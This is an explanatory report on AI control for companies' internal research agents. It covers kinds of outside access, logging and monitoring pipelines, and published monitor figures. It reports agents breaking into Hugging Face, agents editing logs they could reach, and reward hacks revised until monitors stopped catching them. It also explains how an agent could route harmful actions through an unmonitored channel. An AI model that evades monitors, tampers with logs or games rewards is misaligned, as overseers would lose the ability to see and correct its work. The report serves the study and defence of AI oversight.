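# Access to AI companies' deployment systems as the bottleneck for AI control

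## AI control, internal research agents and the kinds of access

AI control is a set of measures meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A member of a Redwood research team helped write the explainer. Control applies above all to AI agents, which are models that answer questions and also take actions, such as running commands, editing files and starting programs.

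Alignment aims to produce models that do not attempt harm, whereas control assumes that alignment may have failed and limits what a misbehaving model can do. Developers have reason to want both because they cannot determine a model's goals by reading its code. Training that discourages bad behaviour may remove the tendency, or may only make it rarer and harder to see. An attacker can also plant a bad tendency by slipping doctored data into the training set. CSET likens testing a model before deployment to a background check on an employee. In that analogy, control corresponds to the precautions an employer keeps up after hiring.

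A control protocol is a set of rules for what an agent may do, which of its actions get checked, who or what checks them, and what happens when a check fails. One simple rule lets an agent propose a change to a company's code but requires a person to approve it. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do around the clock, so in many protocols a monitor, which is a model or program, reads the activity first and flags anything that looks harmful. A person may then review the flagged action, or the software may block it and have the agent try again. Monitors use computing power, approvals slow people down, and skilled reviewers are scarce, so CSET expects AI companies under competitive pressure to find such measures hard to justify.

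A control protocol takes effect only through the logs, permissions and monitors that a company actually uses. One view in the field is that outsiders lack access to these systems more than they lack access to models or training. Judging that view requires knowing what internal research agents do, how the conditions they run under differ from a public chatbot's, and what "access" can mean.

### What internal research agents do

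An internal research agent writes code, runs experiments, or trains and tests models inside an AI company. CSET identifies these agents as the most immediate use for control because they may work close to the systems that produce the next model. It describes two harms. An agent could run unauthorised experiments on the company's computers, which CSET calls an internal rogue deployment, or it could covertly manipulate a later model's training so that the model shares the agent's goals.

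For a long time, outsiders had little evidence of how much of this work agents did. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the existing data came mostly from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect practice, and proposed metrics for companies and others to track. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

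In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published such evidence. All of the figures are self-reported.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio measures how busy the agents are and is little guide to how much they accomplish. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. They now do more of that work, as well as more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of what they write. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would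 take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still need considerable direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic used another scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development on that scale, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below it, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction, and none of it was fully autonomous. Around 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

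The 26% figure warrants some caution. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. One set of Claude models investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Because Claude models were rating Claude's own share of the work, they may have overstated or understated it, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without the records.

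The nearest thing to an outside assessment is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, which fits the companies' own accounts of agents that do a great deal under supervision. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of the assessment.

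### Internal deployment and how it differs from a public product

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI models in its research, engineering and operations. The model may be the same one that customers use, but it usually runs in a different environment.

Internal access differs from customer access most in the permissions the model has. A customer reaches a model through an interface that meters and logs requests and gives the model few powers over the company's own machines. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) list additional permissions an internal system may have: read access to private code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Employees may also be able to rewrite its standing instructions or change which tools it can use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix,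 Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that, without deliberate limits, an internal system could end up with permission to read and change its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the oversight mechanisms meant to monitor it.

Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. Internally, researchers sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with the research. Stix and colleagues add that a company can lose customers and reputation by releasing an unsafe product, but has less of this incentive to make a tool safe when only its own staff use it.

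Outsiders can learn about a public model from user complaints, independent tests and press coverage even if the developer doesn't cooperate, but they know only what the company chooses to disclose about an internal one. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Staff also retrain internal systems and connect them to other tools without numbered releases, so an assessor has no fixed version to assess.

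These contrasts are less certain at any given company than the lists suggest. Stix and colleagues called their own account speculative because in April 2025 there was no public evidence about what internal systems were allowed to access, and Kwon and Casper mostly describe what internal deployment can involve. OpenAI's September account provides some firmer evidence. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that hosted training environments, then restored it with significant additional restrictions, and in August it confined its new flagship model, Astra, to higher-security research environments. Internal safeguards can fail, and they can also become much stricter within a few weeks, so an outsider's description of them from June would have been wrong by September.

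### Five kinds of access

People who call for more outside access to AI companies often mean different things by it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed classification in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They grade access to the model as black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internals) or white-box (all internals), and treat information about the model and time for the work separately. Their classification is meant for testing models for dangerous capabilities. For control, it helps to draw the lines a little differently and to make access to the company's running systems a separate category.

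| Kind of access | What a holder can do | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inference access | Send a model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning | Does the model behave differently on some input that nobody has tried? |
| Training access | Fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), or study its training runs, data and checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) | What can the finished model reach once the company puts it to work? |
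| White-box access | Inspect the model's internals, such as its weights or its activations (the values it computes while running) | If the model misbehaved at work, would anyone notice? |
| Infrastructure access | Inspect or test the live systems that run, record, restrict and monitor the company's agents | Would the model attempt harm if it had the chance? |
| Access to staff and documents | Interview employees and read internal reports, policies and test results | Do the systems work the way the staff and the documents describe? |

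Inference access is the usual kind, and much control research needs nothing more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on an assigned task while pursuing a second, different one, and another model reviewed their actions to try to catch them. METR varied the strength of the agent and the reviewer to measure how detection depends on the gap between them. Such findings help a company design a monitor, but they do not show whether its installed monitor sees all of its agents' activity or whether anyone reads the flags. Short access periods also limit this method. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

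Training access spans two categories in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, who class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. It mainly helps evaluators draw out abilities that a model does not show when merely asked, which gives a better upper bound on what the model could do. White-box access also lets evaluators examine and alter a model's internal states. Attacks on these states have exposed dangerous behaviour that questioning alone missed, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. White-box access carries a security risk, because someone who can study the internals closely may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Companies can lower that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a restricted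 interface or on site.

The scheme covers infrastructure access less than the other kinds. Charnock and colleagues provide for hands-on testing of the safety filters around a model, but for most of the other systems around it, the company only hands over information: which tools the model can use, how the software that runs it as an agent is built, how accurate the monitors are, and, at the fullest level of disclosure, what provisions govern employees' access. That may well be enough for a capability test. For control, reading that a monitor covers every agent is weaker evidence than sending a harmless test action through the live system to see whether an alert reaches anyone.

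Access to staff and documents lets reviewers cover a lot quickly, and it can expose weak reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no fault with how the company had presented the available evidence but recommended a larger sample and finer response options in its staff surveys. Employees' beliefs can also be quite inaccurate. Infobae reported that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain in speed does not carry over to the whole company.

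Charnock and colleagues conclude that one form of access does not appear to substitute for another. Even an evaluator with the full training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor by questioning the model, and extra information is of little use to someone with only a few days to read it. Their argument is about models, but it seems to apply to the systems around them too. An evaluator cannot learn what permissions a model's account has from white-box study of the model, or what the model would do with those permissions from a complete list of them.

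### Who the outsiders are

Four types of organisation seek these kinds of access. Non-profit evaluators have had some of the closest contact with the companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists capability evaluations of models from several developers and continued help to AI companies in developing their safety policies. An organisation that does both gets to know the companies well, but also has working relationships to protect. Redwood Research is also in this group, though it mainly researches control methods.

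Academics, such as Casper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, more often work with public products, published documents and models whose weights anyone can download. They are freer to publish but usually have less access to AI companies' internal systems.

Government institutes form a third group. As of April 2025, Stix and colleagues counted bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France, and the European Union's AI Office. Government institutes can still be given limited access. The UK AI Security Institute was among the evaluators that had so little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

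Commercial auditors check a client's practices against a standard for a fee, as they already do in finance and information security. They bring routines that the AI field is still working out, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, on-site rooms for reading documents, and logs of everything the auditor opened. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator serving several AI companies may carry know-how from one client to the next. Companies will worry about this more as evaluators get deeper access, and that access may soon become much deeper. Bloomberg's Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to its own employees' access.

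## The argument that access to deployment systems is what outsiders lack

Plans to give evaluators the same access as employees assume that the missing evidence about control sits inside the companies. The argument for that assumption has four steps:

1. Outsiders can do much of the research on control with inference access alone.
2. A claim that a company has its agents under control is a claim about the whole system around the model, including permissions, monitors and the people who answer alerts.
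3. The facts about that system lie inside the company, and they change often.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot enforce a control protocol there, and they cannot confirm that the company enforces one.

Different authors support different steps, and none of the works discussed here sets out all four. The four steps also don't imply that deployment access is the bottleneck, because outsiders could be held back more by the lack of something else, such as training access or a commitment from the company to act on what they find.

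### The support for each step

Most of the support for the claim about research comes from Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work*. The field's main method is the control evaluation, in which a red team makes a model attempt sabotage in a test setting and a blue team designs a protocol to stop it. Redwood would give work on such settings roughly a third of current control resources, and it expects the work to scale easily once a good setting exists. It also considers decentralised research on individual safeguards reasonable for now. Little of this requires access to a company's live systems. Inference access is not always enough, though, because red teams usually want to train the attacking model so that a clumsy attack doesn't make the protocol look good. Redwood names a different bottleneck, a shortage of good test settings, which outsiders can work on themselves.

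An earlier post, Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, said that AI companies have a duty to control their powerful AIs. It judged that they could implement adequate measures for the first AI systems capable of transformative work without a fundamental research breakthrough. If that is right, most of the remaining work is implementation, which happens inside companies. However, this judgment was a forecast and covered only those early systems.

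Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) give the fullest support for the claim about the whole system in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They applied three hazard-analysis methods from systems-safety engineering to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They count control as lost once people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This can happen without any part of the system breaking. In one scenario, the monitor works and the safety team can shut the agent down, but the alert waits in a queue and the shutdown comes after the damage. In another, the company switches to a new model overnight and leaves its monitors tuned to the old one. Testing the model by itself would reveal neither problem. The researchers reconstructed the company from public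 documents, so the scenarios show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

The changes can also escape notice. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that staff adjust daily after an assessment in January. By March it may be substantially different, even though no single change was large enough to require a new report under the company's own criteria.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions for companies to answer about facts that outsiders lack. The questions cover how long agents work without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how the company has stress-tested its safeguards, and what it plans to do when it sees concerning behaviour. Companies answer some of these questions, but Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain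 in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies disclose this information voluntarily, sporadically and each with its own metrics, which makes it hard to compare companies or follow one over time.

The conclusion about verification fits what evaluators have been able to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside access depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to inference. Even the deeper pilots added at most some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model that do not refuse requests, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Two evaluations inside companies have since gone further, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations still do not reach the live systems. That paper comes closest to stating the whole argument. It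 holds that some risks from internal use are difficult or even impossible to evaluate directly and securely from material a company can share externally. However, it concentrates on verification, and enforcement needs a different argument.

### Designing, enforcing and verifying a safeguard

Outsiders already design safeguards by writing control protocols and testing them against a model that tries to defeat them. But Redwood Research is unsure how much security and monitoring software outsiders can prototype. It expects human processes, such as auditing agents' work or escalating an emergency, to be easiest to develop inside the companies.

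To enforce a safeguard on a running system, someone has to withdraw a permission, hold back a code change or stop a job, and that takes authority over the company's systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to name the person or role responsible for each decision with real effects, such as merging or deploying code. If no one is named, an alert can be escalated without leading to a decision that anyone is accountable for.

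Carlucci and colleagues looked for such owners in companies' published safety frameworks and in the regulations that apply to them. They found a role with authority to widen deployment, but nobody named as having the power to pause or restrict an internal deployment. They also found nobody named as responsible for writing the policies that sandboxes and access controls apply. The companies may well have such people and not mention them.

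An outsider who can read every log still can't stop an agent. Stix and colleagues therefore assign enforcement to two bodies inside the company, a board that oversees internal deployment decisions and a team that does technical monitoring and human review. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that embedded assessors report findings and make recommendations to a designated senior employee, but the company decides what to do. The assessors can take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body if nothing else works. Redwood Research warns that even a finished safeguard may need "substantial politicking" inside the company, and more staff than the company has assigned to such work, before anyone installs it.

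Access to the running system directly helps outsiders verify whether a safeguard works. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' live X-ray feeds. The test would probably make the company's safeguards look better than they are, because people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test. But it would cover the human reviewers, whom nobody has publicly tested in this way.

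Verification can also improve enforcement indirectly. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues expect companies to follow their own rules more closely when outsiders can check their compliance, and they cite a finding that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. The effect depends on the company caring what the outsiders say.

### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much can depend on facts that only the company has. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real company.

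When an agent attempts a harmful action, the company stops it only if the action reaches a monitor, the monitor flags it, and a person or program acts on the flag before the harm happens. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that reach a monitor, *d* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *r* the share of flagged actions that the company stops in time. The chance of stopping a harmful action is *c* × *d* × *r*. Multiplying the shares is valid even if the stages influence one another, because each share counts only the actions that got as far as that stage.

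An outside team tests the monitor and finds that *d* is 0.80. The table shows what follows under different conditions inside the company.

| Conditions inside the company | c | d | r | Chance of stopping the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of actions monitored, slow response | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Same, with a better monitor | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same, with a perfect monitor | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
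| Nearly all monitored, slow response | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Half monitored, fast response | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Nearly all monitored, fast response | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Same, with a better monitor | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A team that knows only *d* can say that the chance is between 0 and 0.80, a range too wide to help a regulator much. Where coverage and response are poor, fixing them would raise the chance by 55 percentage points, while better monitors could raise it by at most four.

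The result depends heavily on the starting values. In a company that already monitors nearly everything and responds quickly, a better monitor raises the chance from 0.71 to 0.85, and outside research on detection becomes the most useful contribution. Determining which case is closer to reality requires measured figures for coverage and response, and companies publish only some of these.

Even *d* may not carry over from an outside test. The company's agents do different work from the test agents, and its monitor may see less of each action than the researchers' monitor saw. Response is even harder to study from outside because it depends on time. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the delays before the flag, before someone reviews the flag, and before someone fixes the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began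 reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. Whether that was fast enough depends on what the agent was able to do. It would probably be soon enough to stop an agent slowly spoiling a research project, but far too late to stop one copying sensitive files out of the company.

Harmful plans often take several actions, which gives the company more chances to stop them. If it had an independent 0.16 chance of stopping each of five actions, it would stop at least one about 58% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because an agent working in an unmonitored part of the system would escape monitoring on all five actions.

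### Why average coverage misleads

The same problem makes a company's overall coverage figure misleading. Suppose 99% of agent activity passes through monitored channels and 1% through an unmonitored one. If harmful actions were spread at random, *c* would be 0.99. But an agent that has discovered the unmonitored channel, and can choose to work there, has no reason to act at random. If it takes all its harmful actions there, *c* is zero, and so is the chance of stopping it, however good the monitor and the reviewers are. If it takes half of them there, *c* is 0.50 and the 0.71 in the table falls to 0.36.

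A monitoring gap can also matter when the agent doesn't seek it out, if the unmonitored work happens to be the dangerous work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored, yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to such tests.

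A more useful figure would give coverage separately for the activity that could do the most damage, such as work with model weights, training systems or the monitors themselves. To check that figure, an assessor needs to know which activity is in that group and whether an agent can move its work outside the group. Both depend on how the company has configured its systems.

### Could a company build a copy for outsiders?

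The weakest step in the argument is the inference that outsiders cannot check the facts because the facts lie inside the company. A company could build a replica of its environment that has the same agent software, monitors and permission rules but dummy credentials and invented code, and let outsiders attack it from their own offices. Outsiders could then run tests too disruptive for a live system, several teams could work at once, and the company would expose fewer secrets. A good replica would also ease the shortage of realistic test settings that Redwood describes.

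Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that developers could reproduce some features of their systems this way. They reply that outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matches the original, and that the copy would go out of date as the original changed. Keeping it accurate might be more cumbersome for the company than giving the assessors access to the original.

The severity of the first problem depends on how the company makes the copy. During its pilot assessment at Anthropic, METR found a flaw in how the company's systems identified agent activity for monitoring, and described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. An automatic clone of the live system would probably have included the flaw. Engineers building a replica from their own understanding of the system might well have left it out, because they didn't know it was there.

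Outsiders could use a replica to measure *d* and to look for design faults that lower *c*, but they would learn much less about *r*, which depends on real reviewers with real workloads. Carlucci and colleagues distinguish work as people imagine it from work as people actually do it, and a replica mostly captures the first. They describe reviewers who read an agent's explanation before its code and so confirm what the agent said it was doing, even when they are careful and have plenty of time. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to watch the company's reviewers or test them without warning.

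Their study also shows that outsiders can learn a good deal without special access. Working only from public documents, they identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published controls of their generic company, and the lack of information hindered them less than they had expected. The public record was fairly detailed on sandboxes, access controls, monitoring and code review. However, they could not confirm that any of the problems occurs in practice, since only the developers hold the operational data.

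The objection therefore weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Public documents and replicas can take over much of the work, especially the search for design faults. Someone still has to compare the replica with the live system, and repeat the comparison after major changes, but a short inspection might be enough. Inspection findings also go out of date, just as replicas do. What an assessor learns in three weeks on site starts to become outdated as soon as the assessor leaves, which is why Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment.

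### The cost of postponing control engineering

Ordinary engineering decisions can make it harder for a company to install a control protocol that works in a test. A team in a hurry may give its agents one long-lived credential for many systems, because issuing a narrow one for each task takes time, but some protocols depend on checking an action before the agent has permission to take it. The team may keep only the logs that engineers need for debugging, which may not be enough for protocols that rerun an improved monitor over old records. It may also let agents share a memory so that they don't lose track of a project, although some protocols assume that one copy of a model cannot know what another copy did. Each of these decisions is reasonable at the time and may pass a normal security review.

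The shortcuts get harder to remove as more people rely on them, because removing one slows those people down. Some of the losses are permanent, since a company can't go back and log activity it didn't record at the time. Researchers who test protocols in clean settings don't run into these obstacles, so they can't tell which protocols a particular company could still adopt.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards could weaken together over weeks and months. Staff grant more and more exceptions to permission rules and drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the number of code changes grows and the number of reviewers does not. Because these adjustments respond to the same pressures, safeguards meant to back each other up start to let the same problems through. Agent-written code also accumulates, along with agent-written tests and documentation that reviewers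 use to judge the next change. By November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. A company that came to distrust its model would have to re-examine much of its own software.

The pressure to take shortcuts grows as agents get faster. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, which holds that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a project needs 100 days, 20 of them for human review. If agents do the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, of which review is still 20. Halving the review time would then shorten the project by 36%, compared with 10% before the speedup. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

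It is uncertain how much delay raises the cost of control safeguards. Companies have other reasons to keep detailed logs and issue narrow credentials, including ordinary security and debugging, so they may build some of what control needs anyway. They can also partly reverse shortcuts, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it tightened its research environments within weeks. But by OpenAI's account, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote, the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody has published an estimate of what the same safeguards would have cost a year earlier.

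## Logging, monitoring and review of internal agents

Monitors, reviewers and investigators all work from the log of what an agent did, so none of them will see an action that the log omits. Problems can also arise after an action is logged. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failed training run, and during the repair the agent edits a file that determines which data the next model will train on. The edit may be a sensible part of the repair or sabotage. The company needs someone who can tell the difference to review the edit while there is still time to undo it.

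### The path of one action

Carlucci and colleagues describe a layered pipeline for a generic company. Software flags suspicious activity, filters remove some of the flags, a program summarises the rest, and human auditors examine a minority of cases in depth. The table divides this pipeline into slightly finer steps and adds the steps before and after it.

| Stage | What must be true for a control protocol to hold | What only the company can know |
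|---|---|---|
| Recording | The log holds every action, and the agent cannot change it | Which environments write no log, and which accounts can edit one |
| Attribution | The log ties each action to the right agent and task | How the software labels activity, and how often it mislabels it |
| Routing | Dangerous activity goes to a strong monitor | The routing rules and the exemptions from them |
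| Flagging | The monitor flags most harmful actions and few harmless ones | The monitor's accuracy on the company's own work |
| Filtering | The filters keep the real alarms | How many real alarms they discard |
| Human review | A reviewer with enough context reads the case in time | The length of the queue and the reviewers' workload |
| Response | Someone with authority stops the agent or reverses the action | Who is on duty, and how long it takes to stop a job |

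Recording, attribution and routing determine coverage, which is *c* in the earlier calculation. Flagging determines *d*. Filtering, review and response determine *r*, the share of flagged actions that the company stops in time.

When an agent edits a file, a useful record includes the command it ran, the system's response, the time, and any reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The record must also be inaccessible to the agent. The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence that this matters. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents often edited the logs they could access. These edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different mechanism had recorded those transcripts.

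Attribution can determine whether a monitor sees an action at all. Agents often start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a job. If a subagent made the edit and the log doesn't connect it to the original task, the monitor sees a small change to a text file without the context needed to tell that the repair didn't call for it. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, the system missed subagents' calls entirely. Nobody could have found this by studying the model or the monitor, because both were working as designed.

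Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain that running the most capable monitors on all traffic is very expensive, so developers often apply cheap monitors broadly and reserve strong ones for riskier activity. The rules for routing traffic can be wrong. The engineer had asked for routine debugging, so a rule based on the type of task would probably send the edit to a cheap monitor. A rule based on what the agent touched would send it to a strong one, because the file controls training data.

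Monitors do better when they can read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which this access raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. That advantage may not last. OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and has more control over what it writes. At Anthropic, a technical error let the contents of a model's scratchpad influence its reward in 8% of training episodes, which puts pressure on the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. An assessor who has measured a monitor's accuracy on one model therefore has to measure it again on the next.

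Most flags are false alarms, and there can be many of them. Anthropic's most-used internal platform runs around 30,000 agents at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent takes one action a minute, for a total of 43.2 million actions a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand, it produces 43,200 false alarms a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can clear 96 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need 450 reviewers each day for the false alarms alone. Filters that discard 99% of the false alarms would reduce this to about five reviewers. The company can hardly manage without such filters, but each one might also discard the flag on the edited file.

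Reviewing an agent's actions late may help very little. If a reviewer gets to an agent's edit to a training file after the next model has started training, restoring the file isn't enough, and the company has to decide whether to discard the training done so far. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that unreviewed flags matter more during training because harmful behaviour can spread into weights and datasets. Anthropic uses models to screen its training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on), and people check only part of what those models flag. The company acknowledges that the screening missed some problematic environments until a model had already trained on them, and that it has not measured how effective the screening is.

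### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A company can have its software block the edit until a monitor or a person approves it, or it can let the edit go through and have a monitor read the transcript later, which researchers call offline monitoring. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), frontier AI companies use offline monitoring to address risks from their internal agents. Companies also block some actions pending approval. Carlucci and colleagues assume that a person ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it joins the main codebase, and usually has to approve commands that are not on a pre-approved list.

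Blocking an agent's actions until they are checked slows the agent down. For an agent that would otherwise finish 400 actions in two hours, an automatic check that takes two seconds per action adds about 13 minutes. If 2% of the actions also need approval from a person who takes ten minutes to respond each time, those eight approvals add another 80 minutes, which is most of the delay.

Blocking can also require a lot of computation, because a monitor usually needs the earlier context to judge an action. If it rereads the whole history before each of 400 actions of similar length, it processes about 200 times as much text as a monitor that reads the finished transcript once. Engineers can avoid much of this work by saving the monitor's intermediate computations or by showing it only the last few actions, but a monitor that sees only the last few actions may miss a plan that the agent has spread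 over a long task. An offline monitor also sees later steps, which may reveal what an earlier one was for.

Offline monitoring reviews actions after they happen, so it can't prevent them. Carlucci and colleagues single out a 30-minute monitoring delay as a concern because agents act so fast. An agent that acts every 20 seconds takes 90 actions in that time. An engineer can still reverse an edit to a version-controlled file 30 minutes later, but not a transfer of data out of the company.

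A company can combine the two methods by applying the most resource-intensive checks to the steps that are hardest to reverse. In the running example, it could let the edit through at once but refuse to start the next training run until a monitor and a reviewer had dealt with every flag on the files that run uses. The agent would lose no time, and the review would still come before the harm. Setting this up requires knowing which later steps depend on which files, and this differs from company to company.

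Assessors have little outside standard for judging how a company logs, monitors and reviews its internal agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents in real time at the volume businesses now deploy them. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found after three workshops and a literature review that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI were still at an early stage. Both sources cover deployed AI in general, including in banks and hospitals. AI companies may well monitor agents better than their customers do, but an assessor who inspects one still has to work out what good monitoring looks like.

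### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. The table lists their main claims. Each company measured its own system, and no outsider has confirmed the figures.

| Claim | Date | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic | 2026 | Traffic from internal coding agents |
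| OpenAI: the monitor flags everything that employees flag | 2026 | Transcripts that employees had flagged independently |
| Anthropic: monitors catch more than 80% | 2026, in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview | Synthetic attacks |
| Anthropic: training monitors reliably detect about 90% | 2026, in the same update | Known reward hacks |
| Anthropic: it has not extensively evaluated summarisation and human review | August 2026 | No figure |

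OpenAI's coverage figure comes from its account of how it monitors internal coding agents for misalignment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite it but do not specify what counts as traffic, and the unit could considerably change what the figure means. If OpenAI counts sessions, an unmonitored session that runs for a week counts as much as a one-minute question. If it counts words or tokens (the fragments of text that models process), a short but dangerous command barely affects the figure.

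As GovAI points out, OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with its employees is a weak test of detection, because employees may catch only the obvious cases. If employees notice five of 100 harmful transcripts, a monitor that flags those five and misses the other 95 matches the employees but has a catch rate of 5%. The comparison does show that the monitor doesn't overlook things that people working alongside the agents can easily see.

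Anthropic's figure is a better measure of detection, because the company knows how many attacks there were. It constructs synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might do, then runs its monitors on them and counts the flags. The result depends on how closely these attacks resemble real ones, and no one has a confirmed set of real attacks to compare them with. A model trying to avoid notice would presumably choose the kind of harm the monitors catch least often, so the average over all kinds may overstate how often the monitors would catch such a model.

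The 90% figure concerns a different system, Anthropic's training monitors, which it tested on reward hacks it already knew about. A reward hack is a trick that earns a model a high score in training without doing the task properly. In a harsher test, a model could revise its hacks repeatedly, and around 40% of the tested hacks then scored too low to count as serious. Anthropic concluded that the monitoring withstands a single attempt at disguise but not persistent ones, and it considers the harsher test unrealistically adversarial. It also notes that it does not train its models against these monitors, which would be the most obvious way for a model to practice disguising its hacks.

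All these figures measure only how often monitors flag attacks. GovAI notes that Anthropic doesn't report how often a flagged synthetic attack gets through the later filters and reaches a person. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see. The company then identifies only about half of the attacks (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.50), and some of those too late. The 70% and 90% are invented, and the true rates might be much higher.

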